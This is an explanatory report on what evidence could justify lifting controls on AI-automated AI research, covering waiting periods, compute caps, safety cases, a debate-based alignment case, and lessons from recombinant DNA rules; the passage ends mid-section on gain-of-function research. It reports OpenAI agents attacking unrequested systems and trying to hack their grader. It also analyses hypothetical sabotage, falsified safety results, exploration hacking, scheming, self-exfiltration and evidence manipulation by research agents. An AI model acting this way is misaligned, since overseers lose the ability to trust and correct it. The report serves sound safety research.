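# What evidence could justify lifting controls on AI-automated AI research?

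## What are the controls, and what would lifting them mean?

Automated AI research is AI research and development carried out largely by AI systems. Building a new model (the trained program behind a product such as ChatGPT or Claude) involves proposing changes to the training data or the algorithm, writing the code, running experiments, reading the results and deciding which changes belong in the next big training run. A few years ago people did nearly all of this work, but AI agents (models that can act on a computer over many steps) now do a growing part of it. If the resulting model is better at AI research than the one that helped build it, it can help build a better one still, and so on. This process is called recursive self-improvement.

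In September 2026 two people close to the process asked for it to slow down. Dario Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote as chief executive of Anthropic, the maker of Claude, that recursive self-improvement could "outrun our ability to understand and control these systems". The same month Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reported that Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, wanted companies to slow down voluntarily and governments to impose safety rules. Since then Anthropic has adopted a limit on the use of AI in AI research, and forecasters and members of the US Congress have proposed others. Such limits are controls. (AI control, a separate term, means safeguards meant to prevent harm even if the model works against them.)

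### How much of the work AI already does

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's agents finish tasks assigned by its researchers without human intervention. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October 2026. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. Success depended heavily on the kind of work. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that the agents succeeded 79% of the time at checking training runs but failed 75% of the time at complex code for inference (running a finished model to answer requests).

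These are success rates on work that researchers chose to delegate. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) cautions that the mix of tasks changed between March and October, so part of the rise may come from researchers getting better at picking jobs an agent can do. People also still supply much of the judgement. Udinmwen reports OpenAI's view that "humans are still central to AI development". The researchers OpenAI interviewed for its November report criticised the agents' research judgement and credited people with the ideas they discussed from the development of GPT-6 Astra. But they also gave an example of small-scale recursive self-improvement. For the later GPT-6.2 Astra, they said that OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, had helped produce key insights about pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a vast body of data.

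Anthropic counts differently, and by its own index Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. Claude "leads" when it completes most of a task from a broad instruction while a person supervises. Some of the ratings behind the index come from Claude. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that Anthropic's scores on clearly defined tasks were improving at 1.9 times their historical rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR thought AI assistance probably explained most of the speed-up, but it had no controlled experiment to go on, and as The Rundown AI also reports, Anthropic redacted much of the evidence that METR found most informative.

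The hazard is a matter of degree, which makes it awkward to regulate. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes a spectrum. At one end, companies use models, as they have for years, to speed up the arithmetic on their chips or to write code that filters data. At the other, a model builds its successor, which builds its own, with no human intervention or understanding. Amodei calls this "full RSI", thinks AI cannot yet do it but may be able to soon, and considers it dangerous for any company to try. Each control described below sets a limit somewhere between those ends.

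### The controls and how anyone would check them

A waiting period is a fixed time after training during which a company may not use a new model to improve future models. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic adopted a 14-day waiting period for each model that goes beyond the most capable models so far. During that time, the model may not be used for research aimed at making later models more capable. Safety and security teams may use it immediately, according to *AI* (Parekh, 2026), a newsletter post on the announcement. Amodei, who compares the waiting period to a control rod in a reactor, proposes that legislation set a longer one, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, which a qualified agency could increase substantially.

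Checking such a promise means establishing when training ended and what the model did afterwards. Amodei would give the job to embedded evaluators, outside assessors with roughly an employee's access to the company. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes a more mechanical scheme. Developers save versions of a model, called checkpoints, at intervals during training. Under the scheme, the developer computes a hash of a checkpoint, a short fingerprint of its exact numerical contents, and files the hash with an auditor. For a set period after filing (ten days to begin with, possibly rising to 90), the company may use that checkpoint only for safety testing and further training.

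The two versions differ in what an auditor has to judge. Under annawang's rule, any internal use other than testing is a breach. Under Anthropic's rule, someone has to decide whether a piece of research aims at capabilities or safety, and a lot of research does both. The stricter rule is easier to enforce, but it keeps the new model away from safety researchers who might want its help. A developer could otherwise avoid the rule by advancing in many steps, each too small to trigger a wait, so annawang compares each checkpoint with the last model that completed its wait. Once any checkpoint in a model family is substantially more capable than that model, the rule covers the whole family.

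A limit on model age works on the same principle with a much longer lag. *How to pace the US frontier*, by the AI Futures Project, an AI forecasting group, suggests that companies do any AI research only with models that finished training perhaps nine months earlier. The group argues that this would slow progress and also delay the point at which the models doing the research are capable enough to sabotage it or to shape the next model to serve their own ends. The rule would also constrain companies most when progress is fastest, because models nine months apart would then differ greatly. People who doubt that recursive self-improvement will have much effect therefore have little reason to object to the rule. Auditors would have to judge whether a model's work counts as AI research or help with it, which the group thinks is "doable with some iteration". The group would ideally exempt testing,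 monitoring and safety research, but would drop the exemptions if companies learned to exploit them.

A compute cap limits the computing power that a company may spend on making models more capable, but doesn't restrict its choice of model. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026), also written for the AI Futures Project, describes how a company could account for its chips. The company would log each job's type, user and chip-hours. It would sort the jobs by whether they contribute to capabilities, partly with AI and partly by hand, and convert different kinds of chip into a common unit. It would then publish the totals, which an independent auditor would verify. In the paper's worked example, reallocation cuts capabilities research from 64% to 19% of a company's computing power and raises the share that serves customers from 19% to 51%.

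A cap on capabilities research depends on deciding which jobs count. Larsen and Dean include any job with some benefit to capabilities, even if it also helps safety, but they concede that a crisp definition is hard to give. *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that the government instead set minimum shares of computing power for other uses, say 70% for outside customers and 25% for safety research whose code and results the company must publish, with limited exceptions. That would leave 5% for everything else. A company that slipped capabilities work into the published share would pay for it alone, and its competitors would get the benefit too. However, safety researchers may avoid working with the company's production code if they have to publish what they do with it.

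The most sweeping proposal is the SAFE AI Act, a draft bill that three members of the US House of Representatives, Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer, released in outline on 19 November 2026. It would let a federal body limit how fast capabilities grow and require human oversight. In the announcement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs also promises civil penalties and an emergency power to stop dangerous models, and Maloy describes outside checks on the companies' work. The sponsors are still taking comments on the text, and it is not law.

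Along with its waiting period, Anthropic announced two other steps that slow the company down without restricting what AI does in its research. It postponed pretraining its next model from November to January at the earliest. It also paused the general release of new frontier models so that safety measures could keep up, as Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

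### How much time the controls would buy

Members of the AI Futures Project have tested several of these controls in the project's simulation of how AI progress feeds back into AI research. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives results for the waiting periods and the pretraining delay, and Larsen and Dean give a result for the compute cap.

| Control | What it postpones | Modelled delay | Estimate by |
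|---|---|---|---|
| 14-day waiting period, kept up throughout | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day waiting period, kept up throughout | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks | Lifland |
| 60 to 90 day waiting period | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months | Lifland |
| 60 to 90 day waiting period | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 3.5 to 5 months | Lifland |
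| Six-week pretraining delay | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days | Lifland |
| 15% compute cap from January 2027 | The "intelligence explosion" | About a year | Larsen and Dean |

All of these figures are model outputs with wide uncertainty. Lifland's are medians of broad distributions, and his figure for the 60 to 90 day period assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and applies to every incremental improvement, which he calls a generous assumption. Larsen and Dean call their estimate rough. The delays are also to different things, so the year in the last row is not exactly comparable with the months above it.

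Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, quotes Amodei calling a six-week delay "very substantial". That may well be true commercially, since the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But research continues during those six weeks, so hardly any time is lost in the simulation. Lifland suspects the true delay is slightly longer than the simulation implies.

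Waiting periods have a limited effect for a similar reason. Researchers carry on with the best model that has already cleared its wait, which is only slightly worse. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, ran the same simulation with superintelligence as the endpoint and found that a 60-day wait delays it by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37. Their rough agreement with Lifland is not independent confirmation, because the simulation is the same. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, makes a cruder calculation. He assumes six more generations of Claude before the point of no return and no progress during each 14-day wait, which gives a delay of 84 days, and he regards even this as optimistic.

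In his September essay, Amodei wrote that an extra year or two to make models safe before they reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. By these estimates, neither waiting period would gain close to that much time. The compute cap would gain a year, the bottom of his range, but Larsen and Dean think a year would most likely be too little to prevent an AI takeover.

### Lifting, loosening, expiry and exceptions

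Lifting a control means removing the rule entirely, so that a company may use its newest model to help develop the next one from the first day, with as many chips as it likes. Loosening a control keeps the rule but relaxes its limit, for example by raising a cap from 15% to 30%. A control expires when it ends on a set date. An exception exempts one model or one kind of work and keeps the rule for the rest.

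A rule can expire without any evidence, but lifting it requires a judgement about models that do not exist yet. Releasing a single model early requires a judgement about that model in one job. In annawang's scheme, an auditor could release one named checkpoint early to deal with a specific emergency, such as a harmful model already doing damage, and a standards body would then confirm or revoke the decision.

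When a waiting period expires for one model, the control has not been lifted, because it applies again to the next model. From the fifteenth day, Anthropic's rule no longer stops a new model from working on its successor, even if tests have found something alarming. In that case, another rule or someone's judgment would have to keep the model from that work. The limit on model age also expires for each model in turn. Every model becomes eligible after nine months without having to pass any test, so the level of capability allowed in research keeps rising, nine months behind the frontier. A fixed ceiling on capability would not rise, but the AI Futures Project doubts that one country could sustain it alone unless the ceiling were fairly high.

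The proposals mostly give very little basis for ending a control. In the sentences that set the 14-day wait, Amodei calls it an experiment but names no finding that would end it. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reports him adding that the wait could grow. For the 60 to 90 day version, he gives the agency discretion only to lengthen the period. annawang notes that a wait could last "until you fulfill some condition" but chooses calendar days. The AI Futures Project expects that the cap on the capability of models used in research might rise over time, but gives no test for when. Larsen and Dean intend the year provided by the compute cap to be used to set up a more durable regime, so another control would replace the cap. The sponsors of the SAFE AI Act tie their emergency power to a "serious and immediate danger", but their announcement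 contains no condition for ending a stop or relaxing a limit on capability growth.

Anthropic's pause on general releases comes closer to having a condition for lifting it. According to Parekh's summary, the pause lasts until the company's misuse classifiers, the filters that detect attempts to use a model for harm, improve. There is no stated threshold for how good they must be, and the condition concerns what customers might do with a model. The pretraining delay is meant to allow for better security and alignment, and it has an earliest end date, which Anthropic may push back.

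Two proposals do make progress depend on evidence. Amodei's fifth principle for legislation would block the training or deployment of models that cross certain capability thresholds without matching gains in safety and security. The AI Futures Project describes a regime in which outside assessors estimate the risk each company is taking, and a company may advance when it has a strong safety case. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. The group thinks this regime would be the best one if done well, but the wrong one to rely on for now.

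Governments could also lift a control for reasons unrelated to safety evidence. The AI Futures Project says the United States could speed up again if Chinese dominance became imminent. That decision would be a bet that losing the race is worse than the risk from the models, and a government could make it even if the evidence about the models was terrible.

### A hazard that grows during the test

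An AI company under these controls keeps developing new models while assessors study an existing one, whereas a drug stays the same compound throughout a clinical trial. Amodei says explicitly that pacing does not mean halting training or technical progress, and the company uses each model to help build the next. If METR's figure of 1.9 times the historical rate held, AI would progress about as much during a 90-day study as it used to in 170 days, at least on the clearly defined tasks that METR measured.

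In 2026 a swarm of OpenAI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, and tried to hack the program that graded their work. The damage was small, but Amodei feared in September that within 6 to 12 months a swarm with the same faults and greater abilities could take over the whole internet with a network of hijacked machines. If he is right, a finding that a given level of misbehaviour is tolerable could go out of date within a year, even if the misbehaviour gets no worse.

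In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report for METR that the capabilities that matter for AI research are also becoming harder to measure. annawang expects more capable models to have problems that short tests miss, such as those that appear only over long tasks, through a model's memory or when many agents work together, and would therefore lengthen the waiting period.

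Keeping the controls in place while the evidence improves has drawbacks and can only be done for a limited time. Amodei rejects a full pause partly because it would forgo benefits and partly because authoritarian states might build the technology first. The AI Futures Project, which favours much slower progress than he does, puts the American lead over China at about four to eight months. It estimates that China would need around a year to catch up if the United States stopped, since Chinese companies learn so much from American models. An international agreement could provide years of extra time, perhaps decades. Without one, the group thinks, domestic controls can provide only a year or so, and a safety result that takes three years to establish would come too late to inform them.

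## What would the evidence have to show?

The AI Futures Project would let a company advance when it has a strong safety case. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), the British nuclear industry formally adopted these documents in 1965, and makers of cars, aircraft and medical systems followed. AI companies and government institutes took up the idea in about 2024. Safety cases give the clearest account so far of what someone would have to prove to get a control lifted.

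### The parts of a safety case

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) divides a safety case into claims, evidence and arguments. A claim is a statement that is either true or false, such as "this model cannot sabotage a training run without our noticing". Evidence, such as a test result or a proof, establishes facts. An argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim.

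Suppose reviewers find no sabotage in 10,000 pieces of code that a model wrote. This supports lifting the control only if the reviewers would have recognised sabotage and the model will behave the same way once the control is gone. A good safety case also lists its defeaters, the possible facts that would undermine it. One defeater here is that the model knew about the review and avoided sabotage for that reason.

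METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion that the company's models posed very little catastrophic risk by automating research. This doesn't mean the risk was high, since a conclusion can be true even when the argument for it is too weak. Outsiders can spot such gaps more easily when the argument is spelled out, a benefit that *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) lists.

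Every safety case also applies to a particular setting. With controls lifted, that setting is demanding because the company's newest model works on its successor inside the company's real research systems, with no waiting period and no cap on chips.

### Three lines of argument

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025, written largely at the UK AI Security Institute) describes three kinds of argument that developers will need as models become more capable. They would first argue that the model cannot do serious harm (inability), then that safeguards would stop it even if it tried (AI control), and finally that it would not do serious harm even if it could (trustworthiness).

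The argument that a model is unable to cause harm fails for a capable automated researcher, because the skills that make it useful also make it dangerous. A model that can find a subtle bug in a training run can probably plant one, and a model that can design a safety experiment has the knowledge to fake a convincing result. A company that wants the control lifted because the model is good at this work can hardly argue that it lacks these skills.

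A narrower version may last longer. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary safety framework, accepts evidence that a model cannot carry out *irreversible* sabotage, which in practice usually means sabotage that nobody notices. A model might be able to write a subtle bug but be unable to hide it from a determined reviewer. But any new model could turn out to have both abilities, and Anthropic expects a case to rely heavily on such limits only while the risk is "merely plausible". After that, the case has to rest on safeguards, the model's trustworthiness or both.

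### Why the case must cover more than one model

Lifting a control removes it for future models too, so tests of the current model are not enough to justify the decision. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) describes several ways a misaligned research agent could do damage through its work. The agent could put dangerous goals into the training data for the next model, falsify the results of a safety experiment, or fail to report bad behaviour when grading another AI. In each example, the harm might appear only in the next model. The evidence therefore has to show that the research process would catch such sabotage and that the models it produces are safe.

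Theft also matters more for a model that can do AI research, because it could keep improving in the thief's hands, while an ordinary model stays as capable as it was when it was stolen. A model that copied itself out of the company could also keep improving and become extremely dangerous only months or years later.

The company must also be able to reverse the decision. If it discovers in June that a model has been sabotaging research since March, it needs to know which data, code and results the model touched, and it needs an earlier model that it still has reason to trust. Otherwise, the damage already done would remain in every later model even after the company reimposed the control.

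Clymer and colleagues turn some of these demands into a list. They held a two-day workshop with 20 participants from universities, companies, civil society and government in several countries, which agreed on four minimum safeguards:

1. Developers fully understand how they train and test their models and why they believe them to be safe, down to the details that matter for safety, even when AI does much of the work.
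2. Developers have robust tools to detect AI agents that seriously misuse computing power, for example by starting unauthorised training runs.
3. Developers quickly tell their home governments about any potentially catastrophic risk that arises from AI-accelerated research.
4. Developers have enough security to stop both people and AI systems from stealing critical AI software.

The first two safeguards should be in place by the time AI agents automate most of a company's research and engineering. By the paper's definition, that point comes when losing the agents would hurt productivity more than laying off half the researchers and software engineers. The other two are due later, by the time agents could reach catastrophic capabilities quickly (within a year, say), with little human help and less than 100 times the computing power then used to train a leading model. Catastrophic capabilities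 are those that would let agents disrupt key government institutions or kill tens of millions of people.

As the title suggests, these safeguards are a minimum. A company could have all four and still build a successor with dangerous goals. The list also includes little on reversal beyond a plan to restrict or shut down suspicious agents. Even this minimum is demanding. The understanding and the detection tools must hold up against agents that try to defeat them, unless there is strong evidence that the agents are trustworthy. Most of the practices take more than two years to prepare, according to the paper, while the AI Futures Project thinks domestic controls can provide only about one year.

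The first safeguard is already in some doubt. Anthropic has warned investors in its share prospectus that it "may lose visibility across certain processes" as it speeds up its work with Claude (quoted in Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*).

### A worked case for an AI research agent

Buhl and colleagues sketch a detailed trustworthiness case that a developer could make for an AI research agent inside an AI company. Much of the evidence the case calls for does not exist yet.

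The company in the sketch runs two copies of a slightly superhuman model. One copy discusses research with staff but cannot run code. The other, the agent, works in a datacentre with no outside connection. Staff send it a question, it works for perhaps 12 hours on a task that would take people one to two weeks, and it sends back something like a research paper. Staff then reset the datacentre. The sketch covers one danger, which is that the agent sabotages the research.

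The developer trains the agent through debate. One copy of the model, the prover, breaks its answer to a question into smaller claims. Another, the estimator, gives each claim a probability. A simulated human judge rules on the smallest claims, and training rewards the debaters according to the outcome. The developer hopes that honesty is the winning strategy. To argue that this training makes the agent safe, the developer must defend four claims.

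**Training has taught the model to play the game well.** This means that training has reached an approximate global equilibrium, in which neither debater could do much better by changing its policy. The developer would need a proof that such an equilibrium exists for debaters with realistic computing power, and training results that have levelled off. But results also level off if the model deliberately avoids certain good strategies so that training never reinforces them, which researchers call exploration hacking. The developer also needs an exploration guarantee, which is evidence that the model is not passing up high rewards. Nobody yet knows how to get a robust one, and Buhl and colleagues call this a major gap. Nobody has shown that standard training methods would find the equilibrium in a reasonable time, either.

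**A model that plays well is nearly always right.** At equilibrium, the model must be wrong in at most a small fraction ε′ of cases. Debate is meant for questions whose answers people cannot check, so the developer would instead compare it with an imaginary procedure that follows every possible argument and counterargument to its end and asks a judge about each one. The developer would have to prove that debate gives nearly the same answers as this procedure, and then show that the procedure's answers are mostly true.

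Both steps have weaknesses. A dishonest debater might win with an obfuscated argument, one whose flaw neither side has the computing power to find. The proposed form of debate is designed to make such arguments lose, but it gives useful answers only when small changes in the probabilities do not change the result. Otherwise the system returns no answer, which is unhelpful but safe. The sketch leaves out the evidence that this condition holds. Human judges also make systematic mistakes, and some good research judgement may be impossible to defend step by step. In experiments, debate has helped judges when the debaters had information that the judges lacked, but this benefit has not carried over to cases where the debaters had little or no extra information.

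**The model stays honest in use.** The error rate must stay below a slightly higher limit, ε, after deployment. The developer would keep putting the agent's actions and answers to debate and retraining it on the results. This requires fairly ordinary evidence that retraining happens often enough and reaches every copy.

**The remaining errors cannot add up to a disaster.** The sketch assumes that every error is as harmful as a skilled enemy could make it. Experts estimate how many bad actions successful sabotage would take, and the developer calculates how likely the agent is to take that many in one run. Suppose the agent takes 10,000 actions and 0.1% of them are bad, so a typical run contains about 10. If the errors are independent, sabotage that takes 50 bad actions will practically never succeed, but if it takes only 5, the agent will reach that number in about 97% of runs. The result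 depends almost entirely on the experts' estimate, which they must make by imagining attacks, and the number needed may fall as retraining makes the agent more capable. A scheming agent could also concentrate its errors in one run, or coordinate across runs despite the resets.

Buhl and colleagues also suggest a version of the conclusion that measures total harm. If ρ is the most harm that one decision can do, *k* is the number of steps between retrainings and *T* is the total number of steps, then the harm compared with a perfectly aligned system grows no faster than roughly

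ρ*k*√*T* + ρε′*T*.

The first term grows more slowly than *T*, so its contribution per step shrinks over time. The second grows in proportion to use, because retraining cannot remove errors that the judges fail to recognise. A level of error acceptable for a month's trial may therefore be too high for a permanent rule change.

The paper concludes that the argument "is not strong with current techniques". Even a complete version would justify much less than lifting the controls. The argument covers an agent that answers questions from a sealed datacentre, where a few mistakes cannot cause a disaster. A model with direct access to its successor's training could do lasting damage with a single action, and Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that their last two claims fail in such high-stakes settings. At best, the argument would support exempting sealed-off research from the controls, including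 the safety research that later arguments will need.

### What safety engineers find wrong

Feakins and colleagues, who work on safety engineering and law at the University of York, argue that AI researchers have adopted the term "safety case" but left out much of the method. They say that an aircraft engine is safe because of decisions engineers made throughout its design, and that crash-free test flights are only part of the case for its safety. AI researchers tend to start their safety cases when the model is finished, and then argue that it is safe because testers found no serious problems.

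This criticism matters a great deal for automated research, where a model can do harm through decisions it makes long before its successor is ready to test. It applies less to the debate sketch, whose main evidence concerns how the developer trains the model. But even that sketch starts from a model that has already been pretrained.

Feakins and colleagues also point to a published safety case for cyberattacks that offers evidence for a claim with no argument connecting the two. They find the definitions of harm unclear. An influential early framework counts only catastrophes that cause thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage, and they ask whether a badly specified goal becomes a hazard only when it could do that much harm. They warn that without a systematic search for hazards, a safety case can turn into "paper safety", a bureaucratic exercise that approves what the company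 already wanted to do. They recommend keeping a log of hazards and naming someone responsible for accepting whatever risk remains.

Lee and colleagues agree that AI safety cases need more structure, but doubt that the classical methods are enough. Those methods work best when engineers build to a specification and the system then stays fixed until its next design change. AI developers discover many of a model's abilities only after training it, and often can compare it only with an older system that nobody certified. Lee and colleagues propose that developers update the safety case with each round of tests and each new version. These updates would be especially important in a case for lifting controls, because the purpose of lifting them is to let AI systems change faster.

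### What the companies' own frameworks require

Under Anthropic's policy, the company crosses its threshold for automated AI research if either of two conditions is met. The first is that its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The second is that AI capabilities progress, or look set to progress, at twice the rate expected without significant help from AI, provided that automation is a plausible cause and the trend seems likely to accelerate further. At twice the rate, two years of progress fit into one, so if a normal year brings a ninefold gain in effective computing power (three times the computing power, used three times as efficiently), the faster year brings an 81-fold gain.

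On 10 November 2026, Anthropic told investors that it had met this threshold. Zinner reports that the company based the decision on its overall rate of progress and what it expects from future models, rather than on what it had seen from current ones. A day earlier, it had said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) had already found it plausible that the company's models met the threshold by 15 July, while agreeing that the catastrophic risk from those models was low.

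Once the threshold is crossed, Anthropic plans to pursue ambitious research on security, log all critical AI development and use AI to search the logs for trouble. It also plans to test Claude's alignment, partly by examining its internals, and publish risk reports with at least one outside reviewer. Anthropic has already completed another item on the list, which was to become better at finding ways around its own safeguards than the outsiders it pays to look for them. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* gives 6 October as the completion date and describes a comparison on filters against biological weapons, which provides little evidence about sabotage by a research agent.

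None of these plans is a condition for continuing. The conditions appear in a separate column of recommendations for the whole industry, and they come close to a standard for lifting controls. A developer should make a strong argument that:

- nobody, including teams backed by the most powerful states, becomes significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using or stealing its models
- its own insiders, up to the chief executive, cannot use the models to cause one either
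- the models have no dangerous goals, or are otherwise unlikely to cause a catastrophe on their own

Because AI may have produced much of the evidence by then, the policy says developers should seriously consider whether AI has also manipulated it. But Anthropic does not commit to following these recommendations unconditionally. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a model this capable, it promises to delay development until it has a strong argument of this kind or no longer believes it has a significant lead. It has also made commitments meant to keep it following the recommendations when it can be confident that other relevant developers are too.

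Earlier versions were stricter. Until February 2026, Anthropic had committed to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next capability level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The company says it changed this because the least careful developers would set the pace if careful ones stopped while others carried on. That worry is reasonable, but the policy now requires research and reporting when Anthropic meets the threshold, and the company does not have to prove that continuing is safe unless one of the commitments about competitors applies. The chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy make the final decision. According to Anthropic, the policy was still current on 2 December, three weeks after the company announced that it had met the threshold.

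Buhl and colleagues report that by early 2025 Google DeepMind had committed to writing safety cases for future models that cross its capability thresholds, and OpenAI had committed to writing something similar. What such a case must cover depends on how the company's framework describes the danger. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework, quoted by Clymer and colleagues, referred to the "misuse of models capable of accelerating the rate of AI progress". A safety case written only for that danger would have to address thieves and malicious users, but could leave out sabotage by the model itself.

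### How low must the risk be?

"Safe enough" needs a number, or at least a rule for deciding. The AI Futures Project suggests, as an example, that a government could require companies to incur less than 1% existential risk per month. If the monthly risk is *p*, the risk over *n* months is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At 1% a month, the risk is about 11% over a year and 45% over five years. If three companies each run at the limit and their risks are independent, the total for one year is about 30%.

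| Monthly limit | One company, one year | One company, five years | Three companies, one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 11% | 45% | 30% |
| 0.1% | 1.2% | 5.8% | 3.5% |
| 0.01% | 0.12% | 0.6% | 0.36% |

To keep one company's risk below 1% a year, the monthly limit would have to be about 0.08%. The group offers its own figure only as an illustration. Because a control would be lifted with no end date, the yearly and five-year figures are the relevant ones. A high monthly risk would be less alarming if it were brief. Six months at 1% adds up to about 6%, which some people might accept if the result were a technology that stayed safe afterwards.

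Other standards don't specify a probability. Anthropic recommends that catastrophe not become "significantly more likely", and it may justify a risk in its risk reports by citing the benefits. British safety regulation requires risks to be "as low as reasonably practicable", which means that whoever is responsible must keep reducing a risk until the burden of doing more would be grossly disproportionate to the gain. Feakins and colleagues note that the severity of an existential catastrophe seems to be infinite, which would make even a tiny chance of one unacceptable, and they think this principle eases the problem. It's hard to see how it could, because if the harm is infinite, no burden of reducing it is disproportionate, and the principle gives no stopping point.

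A different problem with a numerical limit is that nobody can measure the risk directly. To show with 95% confidence that an ordinary failure happens less than 1% of the time, a tester needs about 300 representative trials without a failure. For 0.08%, the tester needs more than 3,500. Nobody can run trials of an existential catastrophe, so assessors have to estimate the risk from the parts of the safety case.

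Suppose the risk limit is 1% a year and the assessors think there is a 10% chance that the model is scheming. If scheming is the only danger, the safeguards can have at most a 10% chance of failing against a scheming model during the year. If the assessors put the chance of scheming at 50%, that maximum falls to 2%.

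## How have other fields lifted controls on risky work?

Biologists and aviation regulators have also had to decide when to lift controls. In the 1970s the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) wrote strict rules for splicing genes and then removed most of them. The US government stopped funding certain virus experiments in 2014, resumed in 2017 and began stopping them again in 2025. From 1985 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, let two-engine airliners fly further and further from the nearest airport, and it alone tied its decision to a measured failure rate.

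### Recombinant DNA

Scientists make recombinant DNA by joining DNA from different sources, often so that a bacterium will copy it. When the technique appeared in the early 1970s, some of the biologists using it feared that they might turn a harmless gut bacterium into a cause of epidemics or cancer. In July 1974 a committee led by Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, asked scientists everywhere to put off experiments that would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or a new ability to make toxins, and experiments that would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself inside a cell. This moratorium was to last until scientists had evaluated the hazards better "or until adequate methods are developed for preventing their spread" (quoted in Talbot, *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research*).

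The part about preventing spread was easier to satisfy. In February 1975 about 150 scientists met at Asilomar, in California, and agreed to resume most of the work under containment, although nobody had yet measured the hazard. Donald Fredrickson, who became director of NIH later in 1975, recounts in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (1991) that James Watson called for an end to the moratorium he had helped to launch. By his account, Maxine Singer, one of the organisers, asked Watson what had changed in six months. Fredrickson also points out that answers about the hazard would have to come from the experiments the moratorium prohibited.

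NIH turned the Asilomar agreement into its Guidelines in 1976. The Guidelines banned some experiments and assigned the others to four levels of physical containment, from P1 (an ordinary hospital laboratory) to P4 (airtight cabinets with built-in gloves). They also required biological containment, using microbes that would struggle to survive outside the laboratory. Most researchers used K-12, a strain of the bacterium *E. coli* that came from a hospital patient in the 1920s. Scientists could weaken K-12 further, for example by making it sensitive to sunlight and bile.

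Fredrickson writes in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States* that the Guidelines clearly needed revision within six months. But NIH had included no procedure for changing them, and they stayed "practically frozen" for two and a half years. The molecular biologists who wrote them had also consulted too few experts on infection. In June 1977, experts at a workshop in Falmouth, Massachusetts, reviewed what was known about the bacterium *E. coli* K-12. They agreed that it was harmless and that inserting foreign DNA could not make it cause disease. A working group had made similar calculations for the Asilomar conference, but participants had little time to absorb them.

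Researchers also tested the danger directly by putting the complete DNA of polyoma, an animal virus, into *E. coli* and trying to infect mice. Israel and colleagues found that neither the live bacteria nor the intact recombinant DNA caused an infection, whether eaten or injected. Opponents had gone to court to stop the study, and its design remained controversial. Grist reports the historian Susan Wright's criticism that the planners wanted an experiment that would look good in the newspapers, and that the weakened bacteria did give some test animals tumours. Even on the favourable reading, the experiment tested only one virus in one kind of bacterium, so the case for relaxing the rules still depended heavily on what experts already knew about K-12.

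In December 1978 NIH lowered the required containment for most experiments and exempted those it considered least hazardous. It also created a procedure that let anyone propose further changes. NIH would publish each proposal for comment, its advisory committee would debate it in public, and an official would decide. The rules then changed about every three months. NIH completed a formal plan for risk assessment experiments only in September 1979, after the first big relaxation.

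*The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (Johnson, 1982) describes how NIH later relaxed its rules. In January 1980 NIH lowered containment for many experiments with K-12, the strain used in about 80% of all studies, and in July 1981 it exempted K-12 research altogether. Two scientists, one of them an Asilomar organiser, proposed making the remaining rules voluntary. In February 1982 the committee voted 17 to 3 for an alternative that kept them mandatory for institutions with NIH funding.

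Talbot writes that by 1983 scientists in thousands of laboratories had made millions of recombinant clones without any demonstrated hazard. LeRoy Walters, who served on the committee, estimates in his foreword to Fredrickson's memoir that the episode delayed the research by at most two or three years. The Guidelines still exist, but in August 2026 NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposed replacing them with a policy that would cover all biohazards but reduce the requirements for low-risk research.

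### Gain-of-function research

Gain-of-function experiments give a pathogen new properties, such as the ability to spread more easily. In October 2014 the US government paused funding for new experiments of this kind on influenza, SARS and MERS. *U.S. lifts funding ban on studies that enhance dangerous germs* (Steenhuysen, 2017) reports that the pause followed safety breaches at federal laboratories that handled anthrax and avian flu.

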